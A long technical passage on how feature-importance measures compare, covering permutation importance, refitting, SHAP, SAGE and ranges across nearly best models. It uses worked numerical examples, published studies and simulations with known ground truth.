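For the model x₁ − x₂ above, this is 2 × 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, as before. The formula also covers penalised models. For example, if the features are uncorrelated and standardised, and an L2 penalty shrinks a true coefficient of 3 to 1.5, that feature's permutation importance is 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. It would be 18 without the penalty, and doubling the square of the shrunken coefficient would give only 4.5.

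*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) describes several linear models that give one feature the same coefficient, 0.5, but different permutation importance, and concludes that coefficients miss the correlations among features. This is consistent with the result for least squares, because at most one of those models can be the least-squares fit. In the others, the errors are correlated with some of the features.

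The link also holds for curved relationships. In *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove that if the expected outcome is a sum of separate functions fⱼ(xⱼ), one per feature, and the model has learned it exactly, permutation importance is twice the variance of fⱼ(xⱼ). If the features are also independent, the conditional permutation score is the same, the refit score is half as large, and a model using only that feature reduces the squared error by the same amount as the refit score. All four measures must therefore rank the features in the same order. Impurity importance need not match that order, even under these conditions. Li and Melikechi's example with a continuous and a two-valued feature meets them, yet fully grown trees still give the features impurity importances of 2/3 and 1/3.

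Conditional permutation and refitting agree under broader conditions. *Disentangled Feature Importance* shows that under squared error, with the best possible models, the refit score is half the conditional permutation score, even when the features are correlated and the relationships are curved. The refit score equals the variance that remains in the best prediction when every feature except Xⱼ is fixed.

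The formulas also resolve a disagreement about correlated features. Hooker and Mentch hold the coefficients fixed, so correlation doesn't change the permutation scores in a linear model, and the inflated scores they found in forests come from extrapolation. Gregorutti and colleagues instead hold fixed how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome. Suppose three features each have a variance of 1. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and x₃, which is independent of both, has a correlation of 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, their permutation scores are 0.72 and that of x₃ is 0.50. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, their coefficients fall to 0.4 and their scores to 0.32, below that of x₃. So correlation can raise or lower permutation scores, depending on what else changes with it.

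### One dataset, one model and several rankings

Suppose that a laboratory reading x₁ is the sum of a true signal z and a drift d in the instrument. A control sample measures the drift, so x₂ = d. A second test, x₃ = u, has no drift. The quantities z, u and d are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 9, and the outcome is

y = z + u = x₁ − x₂ + x₃

A linear model with coefficients 1, −1 and 1 predicts it perfectly. The table gives the three features' scores, with all differences measured in squared error.

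| Measure | Reading x₁ | Drift x₂ | Second test x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of standardised coefficient | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out refit | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 |

The features have variances of 10, 9 and 1. Since every raw coefficient has a size of 1, the standardised coefficients are the square roots of these variances, and the permutation scores are twice the variances.

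A model refitted without the reading has no information about z, so its error is 1, the variance of z. A model refitted without the drift has to estimate z from the reading alone. Because z makes up a tenth of the reading's variance, the best estimate removes a tenth of the uncertainty about z and leaves an error of 0.9. A model refitted without the second test has no information about u, which also has a variance of 1, so its error is 1. The conditional permutation scores are twice these errors.

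The covariance of the reading with the outcome is 1, the variance of z. Dividing by their standard deviations, √10 and √2, gives a correlation of 0.22. The drift is a suppressor, and its correlation with the outcome is zero. The second test's correlation with the outcome is 1/√2, or 0.71.

The second test ranks last by coefficient and permutation importance, ties for first by refitting, and ranks clearly first by correlation. The drift has nine times the permutation importance of the second test but no marginal association with the outcome. The data and model are the same throughout and every number is exact, so neither chance nor a poor fit can explain the differences. The differences are also consistent with the zero-score framework, because all three features are functionally, conditionally and predictively relevant. Those criteria agree on which features matter, even though the rankings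 differ.

There is no neutral ranking either. *Disentangled Feature Importance* builds on an older method by Genizi for dividing explained variance among correlated features. It converts the features into uncorrelated versions that stay as close as possible to the originals, scores those, and passes the credit back to the original features. Here it gives the reading 0.55, the drift 0.45 and the second test 1, which sum to the outcome's variance of 2. The drift gets nearly half of the credit for z because the model can't recover the signal well without it. This is a reasonable way to divide shared credit, but it measures something different from the other scores.

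The size of the drift causes the disagreement. If the drift's variance were 99 instead of 9, the permutation scores of the reading and the drift would be 200 and 198, while their refit scores would be 1 and 0.99. With almost no drift, the reading and the second test would tie on every measure in the table, and the drift would score close to zero.

Large permutation scores of this kind also vary widely among models that predict about equally well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* recommends reporting the range of a feature's score over all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. In the example, among all linear models with a squared error of at most 0.1 (5% of the outcome's variance), the permutation importance of the reading ranges from about 10 to about 34, and that of the second test from 1.4 to 2.6.

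Treating the reading and the drift as one unit removes the conflict, because the unit then gets the same score as the second test on all four measures. Shuffling the two columns together, so that each reading keeps its own drift, raises the squared error by 2. Dropping both and refitting raises it by 1. The corrected reading, x₁ − x₂, has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome and a standardised coefficient of 1.

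## Whether rescaling, ranks or a shared method make scores comparable

Treating the reading and its drift as one unit made the measures agree, but only because the analyst knew that the two columns belonged together. Researchers who compare models usually do something simpler. They rescale all the scores to the same range, compare ranks instead of scores, or apply one post-hoc method to every model.

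### Rescaling

Some studies divide each score by the model's highest score and multiply by 100, so the top feature always gets 100. Others divide each score by the total, so the scores sum to one. The table applies the first rescaling to the scores from the same example.

| Measure | Reading | Drift | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of standardised coefficient | 100 | 95 | 32 |
| Permutation importance | 100 | 90 | 10 |
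| Conditional permutation importance | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out refit | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 32 | 0 | 100 |

The second test's score ranges from 10 to 100, although the model and the data are the same in every row. If the scores are rescaled to sum to one instead, its share ranges from 5% for permutation importance to 76% for correlation. The conditional permutation and refit rows now match, because the original scores in one are exactly twice those in the other. Rescaling removes a constant factor like this, or like the difference between grams and kilograms, but it can't make a coefficient measure the same thing as a correlation.

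Rescaling to a common range also hides how much the features contribute to accuracy. If shuffling the two best features raises the log loss by 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and by 0.002 and 0.001 in another, the features score 100 and 50 in both models. Every rescaled score also depends on the top feature's raw score. If retraining halves that raw score but leaves the others unchanged, and the feature still comes first, all the other rescaled scores double.

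*CASHomon Sets* (2026), which studies collections of well-performing models of several kinds, defends rescaling. It computes permutation importance for every model, averages the results over ten shuffles, and rescales them, keeping the order and relative size of the scores within each model. Rescaling is much easier to defend here than for built-in scores, because every score is originally a rise in error after shuffling. But a rescaled score shows a feature's importance relative to the other features in its model. A blood test can score 100 in one model and 50 in another even if both lose the same amount of accuracy when it is shuffled, because the second model relies even more on another feature.

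### Ranks

According to *SeqMaestro*, analysts can compare the built-in scores of different model families only in rank order. Ranking removes the units and any other difference that doesn't change the order. In a least-squares model, for example, permutation importance is proportional to the square of the standardised coefficient, so it ranks features in the same order as the coefficients' absolute sizes.

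Converting scores to ranks doesn't change what each score measures, so the second test can rank last by permutation importance and first by correlation. The *SeqMaestro* rule rightly excludes comparisons of size, but it doesn't make the ranks mean the same thing. The system also records two numbers that mean the same thing for every model: an importance score from shuffling, and a measure of how well each feature separates the two classes on its own.

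Ranks also discard the gaps between scores. Suppose the top feature has a score of 0.100 and twenty others have scores of 0.020, 0.019 and so on down to 0.001. The top feature would still come first if its score were halved, but an error of 0.005 would move a feature in the middle of the list by about five places. If two features have true scores of 0.011 and 0.010, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.003, the estimates put them in the wrong order about four times in ten.

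Feature ranks can change a lot even within a single class of models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by the loss from leaving each one out, first using only the best small decision tree and then using the 10,000 best. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset and 0.02 and −0.22 on two others, called anneal and bank. The overlap between the top five features, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.8 on anneal, so much of the disagreement there was further down the list. On bank it was only 0.4. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised tau to 0.59 on anneal and 0.64 on bank, and the top five features then matched those from the 10,000 trees on both datasets.

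### One method for every model

Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using model-specific scores to compare models, although they do so themselves when they compare a forest's Gini scores with logistic coefficients. The obvious alternative is a post-hoc method that works for any model.

In *Using machine learning models to predict post-revascularization thrombosis in PAD*, Ghandour, Rodriguez Alvarez and colleagues (2025) predicted blood clots after procedures to reopen leg arteries in 308 patients. They argue that permutation importance allows comparisons between models because it does not depend on model type. That is true of its definition, but they measured importance on the training data, where memorised noise raises the scores. The models also differed in accuracy, which affects the scores because a weak model has little accuracy to lose when a feature is shuffled. Their AUCs on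 other data were 0.76 for logistic regression, 0.68 for XGBoost and 0.63 for a decision tree.

Their handling of missing values could also affect the models differently. They replaced each missing value with the average among patients who had the same outcome, so the replacement reveals the outcome. A tree can isolate that exact value with two splits, which a logistic regression can't do. The two models could therefore rank a feature differently for reasons unrelated to the patients.

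### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is the other common choice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took its formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players. For feature j,

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain j, p is the number of features, and |S| is the size of the set. v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S have their actual values for this case. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, each order has a weight of one half, so

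φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

The SHAP values of a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of dividing this difference among the features also meets two conditions: a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result holds only once the analyst has defined the value function v.

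*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three ways to define a model's output when some features are left out. Marginal averaging fills in the left-out features with values from other cases, ignoring any links between features. Conditional averaging uses only values that fit the features that are kept. The third definition uses one fixed reference value for each left-out feature. To leave out the weight of a very tall patient, for example, marginal averaging tries the weights of all patients, while conditional averaging tries the weights of equally tall ones. Marginal and conditional averaging give the same values in general only if the features are independent.

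For a linear model with marginal averaging, the formula becomes very simple. Adding feature j to any set replaces its average with its actual value, which changes the prediction by the same amount in every order. Hence

φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

If age has a coefficient of 0.05 and the average age is 60, a 70-year-old gets a SHAP value of +0.5 for age. The usual global score, the average absolute SHAP value, is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. For a normally distributed feature, that distance is 0.80 standard deviations, so SHAP ranks such features in the same order as standardised coefficients do.

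This agreement can fail for yes-or-no features. In the earlier example, one patient in a hundred has the rare condition and half have the common one. The two conditions have nearly equal standardised coefficients, but their global SHAP scores on the log-odds scale are 0.04 and 0.24. The rare condition scores lower because nearly all patients are close to its mean, so the average distance from the mean is only 0.02.

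### Marginal or conditional averaging

In the example with the reading, the drift and the second test, take a case with a true signal of 1, a drift of 3 and a second test of 1. The reading is 4 and the prediction is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. If all the quantities are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the SHAP values are:

| Averaging | Reading | Drift | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4 | −3 | 1 |
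| Conditional | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The first row follows from the linear formula. For the second row, a reading of 4 suggests a signal of 0.4, because the signal makes up a tenth of the reading's variance. The drift alone gives no information about the signal, but the drift and the reading together give its value, 1. The reading therefore adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after the drift, which averages to 0.7. The drift adds 0 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the reading, which averages to 0.3. Both rows sum to the prediction, but the second test ranks last in one and first in the other.

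The choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on what the scores are for, as an example with duplicate columns shows. Suppose x₂ is a copy of x₁, both have a mean of zero, and one model predicts x₁ while another predicts ½x₁ + ½x₂. When both columns equal 2, marginal averaging gives x₁ and x₂ values of 2 and 0 for the first model and 1 and 1 for the second. Conditional averaging gives 1 and 1 for both models. An auditor checking which columns a model uses needs the marginal values, since the first model never uses x₂. Someone interested in the data may prefer the conditional values, because they are the same for two models that make the same prediction for every real case.

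Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averaging, but several of their methods for computing it assume that the features are independent, which amounts to marginal averaging. TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, offers both kinds of averaging, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. Two columns labelled "SHAP" can therefore contain different measures.

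### Output scales and approximations

SHAP values have the units of the model's output. Padmanabhan and colleagues plot theirs as probabilities but mention that log-odds are also possible, and the choice can change the ranking of features. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the log-odds only for patients with a 2% risk, and another adds 0.5 only for an equally large group with a 50% risk. The first feature ranks higher in log-odds but lower in probabilities, where it adds about 3 percentage points and the second adds about 12.

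Approximations can differ as well. An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, which means about a million subsets for 20 features and more than a thousand trillion for 50. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP uses only a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee's method for neural networks replaces the network's nonlinear parts with linear approximations, while their formula for linear models needs no such approximation.

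*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies an exact method to a logistic regression and an approximate one to a neural network. It treats the two models' outputs as being on different scales and compares only rankings within each model. That may be stricter than necessary, since an S-shaped curve turns either output into a probability. The paper also requires all methods applied to one model to explain the same output, which is essential. Even then, methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

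### Which SHAP values can be compared across models

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, prove a guarantee for some comparisons across models, using the version of SHAP with one fixed reference value per feature. Suppose two models have the same inputs and reference values, and changing creatinine from its reference value to its actual value always raises the first model's prediction by at least as much as the second's, whatever values the other inputs take. Creatinine's SHAP value is then at least as large in the first model.

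That guarantee does not extend to different features in different models, such as creatinine in a forest and age in a network. Suppose creatinine raises the forest's prediction by 2 when age is at its reference value and by 0 when age is at its actual value. Age raises the network's prediction by 1 when creatinine is at its reference value and by 5 when creatinine is at its actual value. Creatinine has the larger effect starting from the reference values, but SHAP averages the two cases for each feature, so creatinine scores 1 and age scores 3.

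Because marginal SHAP is an average over many reference cases, the guarantee extends to it if both models use the same reference cases and the condition holds for each case. The condition often fails because one model responds more strongly to a feature among some patients and less strongly among others. The guarantee then does not determine which SHAP value should be larger. It also applies only to signed values for single cases, so it does not cover the averages of absolute values in most published bar charts.

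### Sharing out accuracy instead of predictions

A large SHAP value shows that a feature moves the prediction, possibly in the wrong direction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the same formula to accuracy. Here v(S) is the reduction in expected loss from using the features in S instead of always predicting the average. The resulting scores, called SAGE values, add up to the total reduction in loss. SAGE values from different models have the same units if the loss is the same.

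With squared error and conditional averaging, the SAGE values in the running example are 0.55 for the reading, 0.45 for the drift and 1 for the second test, the same shares as Genizi's method gave. But the algorithm Covert and colleagues use in practice relies on marginal averaging instead, which would change the values to 1, 0 and 1. The drift gets zero because adding it first raises the error by 9 and adding it after the reading lowers the error by 9, so its contributions cancel out.

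### The range over all nearly best models

Even a perfectly matched method describes only the models that the analyst happened to fit, which is why *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* recommends reporting a range. In it, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici define a model's reliance on a feature as

model reliance = expected error after swapping the feature's values between cases / expected error without swapping

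Permutation importance can be written as a ratio of the model's error after swapping a feature's values to its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that swapping doubles the error. Using the ratio instead of the difference in error can reverse a comparison between models. If swapping raises the error from 0.10 to 0.20 in an accurate model and from 0.40 to 0.60 in a weaker one, the accurate model has the higher ratio (2 versus 1.5), but the weaker one has the larger rise (0.20 versus 0.10).

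The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance, then finds the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among all models in the class whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model in the class needs the feature, and if the lowest is well above 1, every good model in the class does.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending whose formula is secret. They fitted flexible models that predict the score from public records of 3,373 defendants in Florida, with a tolerance of about 10% of the error. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, so in these data every nearly best model relied more on the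 second group of features than any of them did on race and sex. Including sampling error raises the upper limit for race and sex to 1.73 and lowers the lower limit for the second group to 1.62, so the ranges then overlap slightly. Applying the result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some nearly best model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

The method is useful for comparing importance lists because a class can include several kinds of model, such as linear models and small trees. Suppose creatinine has a reliance of 1.2 in a logistic regression and 1.5 in a forest. If its reliance ranges from 1.1 to 1.6 across nearly best logistic regressions, the whole gap could come from which of those regressions was chosen. When two features are correlated, a good model can rely on either one, which widens these ranges. The ranges are also hard to compute for some classes,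 and Fisher and colleagues leave neural networks as an open problem.

Later work mostly collects nearly best models and calculates importance scores for each one. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for logistic regressions with few features and reports the lowest, average and highest importance of each feature. It also counts how often each feature appears, but this count can mislead when two features are interchangeable. If half of the models use one and half use the other, each appears in only half of the models even though every model includes one of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* describes a method by Donnelly and colleagues that also varies the data, so its results reflect both the choice of model and the choice of sample.

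Including more kinds of model can change the importance scores a feature receives. In *CASHomon Sets*, one collection contained 178 XGBoost models, 66 neural networks, 33 decision trees and some models of other kinds. Most of them gave the feature "priors..0" a rescaled importance between 0.25 and 0.6. In a collection built from only one kind of model, most models put the same feature near 0 or near 1. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such collections contain only the models that the chosen training procedures can reach, so the true range may be wider.

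### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Choose one question and a measure that answers it. Ordinary permutation importance or marginal SHAP suits questions about what the fitted models use. Conditional permutation or refitting suits questions about what a feature adds to the others.
2. Train every model on the same cases and score it on the same held-out cases, with the same loss. For SHAP, also use the same output scale, averaging and reference cases, and the same algorithm where possible.
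3. Check that the models predict about equally well on the held-out cases. If they don't, part of any difference in the scores may reflect accuracy.
4. Group strongly correlated features without looking at the outcome, and shuffle or remove each group as a unit. *SeqMaestro* forms groups in which every pair has a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in size.
5. Refit every model on many resamples of the training data, with new random seeds. *SeqMaestro* draws 100 half-samples to see how often its procedure selects each feature again. For a comparison of models, the analyst should calculate the difference between the models' scores in each resample and report an interval for that difference.
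6. Compare the difference with the range among nearly best models of the same class.

The intervals must include the variation from refitting the model. Covert and colleagues' intervals for SAGE values do not, since they cover only the error from sampling subsets and cases for one finished model. *SeqMaestro* adds two useful checks. The analysis should find nothing when the outcomes are shuffled, and it should find the five known features used to build an artificial outcome.

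Suppose a forest and a logistic regression predict death in hospital equally well. Shuffling creatinine together with the other kidney tests raises the log loss by 0.030 for the forest and by 0.012 for the regression. The difference is between 0.008 and 0.028 in 95% of the refits. If no regression that predicts almost as well as the best one comes close to 0.030, the two kinds of model really do differ, and the forest's predictions depend more on the kidney tests.

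One possible reason is that risk rises sharply above a certain creatinine level, which a straight line can't follow. The analyst can test this by adding a feature to the regression that marks patients above that level. If the regression's score for the kidney group then rises to about 0.030, the shape of the relationship explains the gap. If it doesn't, the regression may be getting similar information from features outside the group, such as age or medication. Either way, the two models were equally accurate, so the gap does not show which of them better describes how kidney function relates to death.

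## Simulations in which the right answer is known

For real patients, nobody knows the exact formula that links kidney function to death, so two importance lists can't be checked against it. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the formula and calculates the outcome from it. If a method gives importance to a feature that the formula leaves out, the experimenter can find out why. Even so, a simulation can have several right answers, because a feature can matter in one sense and not in another.

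### Two accurate models with different lists

Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with five features. X₁, X₃ and X₅ are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. X₂ is a nearly perfect copy of X₁, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 0.001. X₄ is a looser copy of X₃, with noise of 0.1. The outcome is

Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ + noise

where the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained a linear model with all pairwise products and a random forest on 70% of the cases. On the rest, the linear model explained 99.66% of the variance and the forest 99.37%.

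Permutation importance assigned importance to X₁ and X₂ in the linear model, though not in the forest, even though neither feature has anything to do with Y. The linear model contains the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. In the original data x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, so this term changes a typical prediction by less than 0.001. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match and adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the squared error, which was only 0.0103 before. Shuffling a useless feature therefore makes the error about 26 times as large.

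The value 0.36 arose by chance in this sample. The two columns are so similar that, even with 7,000 training cases, the coefficient has a standard error of about 1.2. Another sample could easily have produced 1.2x₁ − 1.2x₂ with the same accuracy. Each useless feature would then have scored about 2.9, not far below the roughly 4.0 for X₄ and X₅. A forest has no coefficients that can grow large and cancel each other out, and splits on X₁ or X₂ hardly improve its predictions.

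Both lists describe their models correctly, since the linear formula does depend on x₁. But it would be wrong to conclude from the linear model's list that X₁ is associated with the outcome. Training a separate model on each feature avoids this mistake. This method identified X₃, X₄ and X₅ as important, which are the three features with a marginal association. Permutation importance missed X₃, presumably because the models relied on X₄ instead.

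Conditional shuffling and refitting picked out only X₅. Ewald and colleagues count this as correct, stating that only X₅ is associated with Y given all the other features. But X₄ is too, because it enters their equation directly and X₃ is only an imperfect copy of it. Without X₄, the best model would use X₃ instead, and its squared error would rise from 0.01 to 0.03. Removing X₅ would add about 2. The refit score of X₄ is therefore about 1% of the score of X₅, which is almost invisible on a bar chart scaled to the top feature, and an analyst who read it as zero would drop a feature whose removal triples the error.

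### Proxies, chains and redundant pairs

Raskutti and colleagues compared more methods on ten data-generating mechanisms. Each had 18 features, of which six had a designed role and twelve were independent noise. They generated seven datasets at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 cases) and measured how much of each method's total importance went to features that were irrelevant in a given sense. Three of the mechanisms concern features that share information:

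| Mechanism | Features | The outcome formula uses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | x₁, and x₂ = x₁ + noise | x₁ only |
| Chain | x₁, then x₂ = x₁ + noise, then x₃ = x₂ + noise | x₃ only |
| Redundant pair | x₁, and x₂ = x₁ + noise | the average of x₁ and x₂ |

Correlation assigned importance to the proxies, as a measure of marginal association should, but the lasso assigned them none. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial counterpart, also pushed the proxies' scores towards zero, more reliably with more cases.

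Permutation importance could not give a proxy any importance in this study, because Raskutti and colleagues applied it to the true formula, which does not contain the proxies, instead of a fitted model. They did the same for integrated gradients, which add up a formula's slopes between a reference input and the actual one, and for a measure based on partial dependence, the average prediction at each value of a feature. Using the true formula isolates the differences between measures, but it also rules out accidents such as the 0.36 in the previous example. A forest trained on the same data would probably split on some proxies, which would give them some importance.

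In the chain, x₁ affects the outcome through x₂, which is called a mediator. Once x₃ is known, x₁ and x₂ add nothing. Correlation still gave them credit, and SAGE was worse than any other method at leaving them out. SAGE's average includes sets of features without x₃, in which x₁ and x₂ help to replace it. Averaging this way is useful for dividing credit among features, but misleading for someone deciding which measurements to stop taking.

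MinSHAP, a variant that keeps a feature's smallest contribution instead of the average, gave the earlier features in the chain a score of zero. But in the proxy mechanism it gave every feature zero, including the ones in the formula. Those features each add only a little once their proxies are known, and taking the minimum of many noisy estimates reduced that small contribution to zero. MinSHAP also missed every feature in two mechanisms based on interactions, where a feature contributes nothing without its partner.

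Permutation importance and the other measures applied to the true formula credited both members of each redundant pair, because the formula uses both. Impurity importance, computed from a fitted tree, also gave the copies a lot of credit. The lasso set the copies' coefficients to zero, and knockoffs credited some of the copies. The leave-one-out refit gave both members scores about as small as those of the twelve noise features. The order of a refit list may therefore be mostly chance when the data are full of near copies.

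Raskutti and colleagues classify the copies as conditionally irrelevant. As with X₄, this is only approximately true, because each copy has some noise of its own, which the outcome formula uses. If that noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, leaving out a copy would raise the lowest possible squared error by about 0.02, while the pair accounts for about 9.

The comparison is also uneven because permutation importance was computed from the true formula, while the refit, SAGE and MinSHAP needed fitted models, usually gradient boosting. When the outcome depended only on interactions, permutation importance found the right features and the refit did not. Raskutti and colleagues attribute the refit's failure to the fitted models, which did not learn the interactions well enough. Permutation importance computed from the same boosted models might have missed those features too.

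### A separate target for each score

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid calling a score wrong for measuring what it is designed to measure. They compare each score with its own population value, the value that unlimited data and the best possible model would give. Their example has an outcome Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent, and a third feature Q that is a proxy for Z. All three have a variance of 1. If Q and Z have a correlation of 0.9, the targets are:

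| Target | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: value of the feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional: value added to the other two | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley: average over all orders | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Q should receive some credit in the third row because it partly replaces Z when only W is known. A method that gives Q no credit is therefore wrong for that row, although it is right for the second.

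Their simulation covers 48 scenarios that vary the number of cases, the number of features, the correlation within pairs and the shape of the outcome formula. In each scenario, they applied the same importance methods to two transformers for tables (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net, which is a linear model with both L1 and L2 penalties. Because every model gets the same methods, any systematic difference in the results comes from the models and how they were trained.

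That difference was large when the outcome depended only on products of features. When k features affected the outcome, the k with the highest refit scores included about 80% of them for the transformers and boosted trees, but only 37% for the elastic net. A linear model without product terms cannot represent such an outcome, so leaving out a relevant feature barely changes its performance. When the outcome was linear, the elastic net predicted best and its importance scores were competitive.

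Training settings also mattered. In the product scenarios, every feature is useless on its own, so scores from single-feature models should be zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divided the sum of the absolute scores by the variance of the outcome. This ratio averaged 0.07 for TabPFN-3, 0.32 for TabICLv2, and between 1.7 and 6.5 for the boosted trees. The boosted trees kept the settings chosen for the full set of features, which can make a single-feature model overfit badly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen accept that tuning each small model separately might shrink the gap.

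### Suppressors in simulated images

Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important if it has a marginal association with the class, meaning that it is associated with the class when considered on its own. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each with 64 pixels, and trained logistic regressions to tell two classes apart. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners, while a disturbance unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right. The upper right pixels are therefore suppressors, which the model can use to subtract the disturbance from the upper left.

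Explanation performance was the chance that a pixel associated with the class scored higher than one that was not. With a strong signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, yet permutation importance scored only about 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. It gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, which contains signal but no disturbance. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, did no better. SHAP's score was in the middle. The Haufe transformation came close to a perfect score, and so did FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with a feature.

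In a later paper, Wilming and colleagues derived the scores exactly for two features. The first is the class (coded −1 or 1) plus noise. The second, the suppressor, is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best linear classifier has weights of 0.70 and −0.71 when scaled to a length of one. Their formulas give a permutation importance of 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. Partial dependence, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP with either kind of averaging also give the suppressor a nonzero score, while the Haufe transformation and FIRM give it exactly zero.

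A version of Shapley values based on explained variance also gives the suppressor zero, but only because it uses a shortcut that calculates each feature's share as its weight times its correlation with the outcome, so a feature with no correlation gets nothing. Refitting the model for every set of features and using the variance each set explains would give the suppressor a positive share, because adding it improves the predictions.

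### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that give suppressors credit "suppressor attributors" and treats the credit as a flaw. The objection is that a suppressor does affect the model's predictions. In the earlier example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, the model uses sex, and a score of zero would hide that from an auditor checking for it.

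Wilming and colleagues reply that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume it is related to the outcome. A doctor who knows that a disease is equally common in both sexes may lose trust in a sound model if sex gets a high score. They also argue that the influence of single inputs reveals little about how a model behaves in normal use, because correlated features vary together.

A drawback of their definition is that neither feature in an exclusive or can count as important, although the two together determine the outcome completely. *cc-Shapley* (2026) agrees that features unrelated to the outcome should not get credit, but argues that looking at one feature at a time misses information that features create together. In its example, the outcome is the product of two fair coin flips, each coded 0 or 1. Each flip alone explains a third of the outcome's variance and both together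 explain all of it, so the remaining third can't be credited to either flip separately.

The definition also makes the model nearly irrelevant to the test, because in these linear data the covariance between each pixel and the class identifies the right pixels without any classifier. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a method detects marginal association, but a poor test of whether it describes a model. By the other definitions, permutation importance correctly gave importance to the pixels in the upper right corner, because the classifier uses them and predicts better with them.

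Wilming and colleagues call their definition preliminary and accept that a model's sensitivity to its inputs can be useful for debugging. They suggest keeping only features that both score highly and are associated with the outcome. This rule works for someone looking for disease markers but would still hide the role of sex from the auditor.

*Feature salience* (2026) describes a case where the distinction matters in practice. A watermark on an image may get a high importance score because the model uses it as a shortcut to the label, or because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation. A model that relies on the shortcut can fail badly on images without the watermark, whereas one that has learned to suppress the variation does not necessarily get worse. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Checking whether the watermark is associated with the label helps, because a shortcut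 requires such an association.

### Attention masks and other gaps

Recent simulations of attention scores mostly run an easier test, which is whether the scores rank informative features above noise. *TabPFN-Wide*, like López-García and colleagues, used tables that contain only informative features and noise. It counted how many informative features were among those with the most attention, and compared the result with a forest's impurity importance. López-García and colleagues also shuffled the column order in every table, because their network attaches a fixed code to each column position and a column's position could therefore partly determine its rank.

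Tables like these show whether attention separates signal from noise, but not which kind of importance it tracks, because they contain no proxies, copies or suppressors. Attention could do well by following either marginal or conditional association. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen included proxies and redundant pairs, as well as two transformers, but left out every model's built-in scores. Recording the attention weights in the same 48 scenarios would be a simple extension. If the weight on a proxy rose with its correlation to the true feature, attention would be tracking more than conditional association.

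Simulated data are also tidier than medical records. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use normally distributed features that are correlated only within separate pairs, and Wilming and colleagues use linear data with suppressors that are unrelated to the class. A real suppressor usually carries a little information about the outcome, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is then unclear how much importance it should get. A method's error rate in such a simulation is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on a hospital's data.

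Wilming and colleagues recommend running simulations with realistic data from the field being studied. A hospital could keep its patients' real measurements, including their correlations and missing values, and replace only the outcome, such as death, with one calculated from a known formula. If permutation importance then gave a high score to a blood test that the formula does not use, the hospital would know to distrust a similar result for real deaths.

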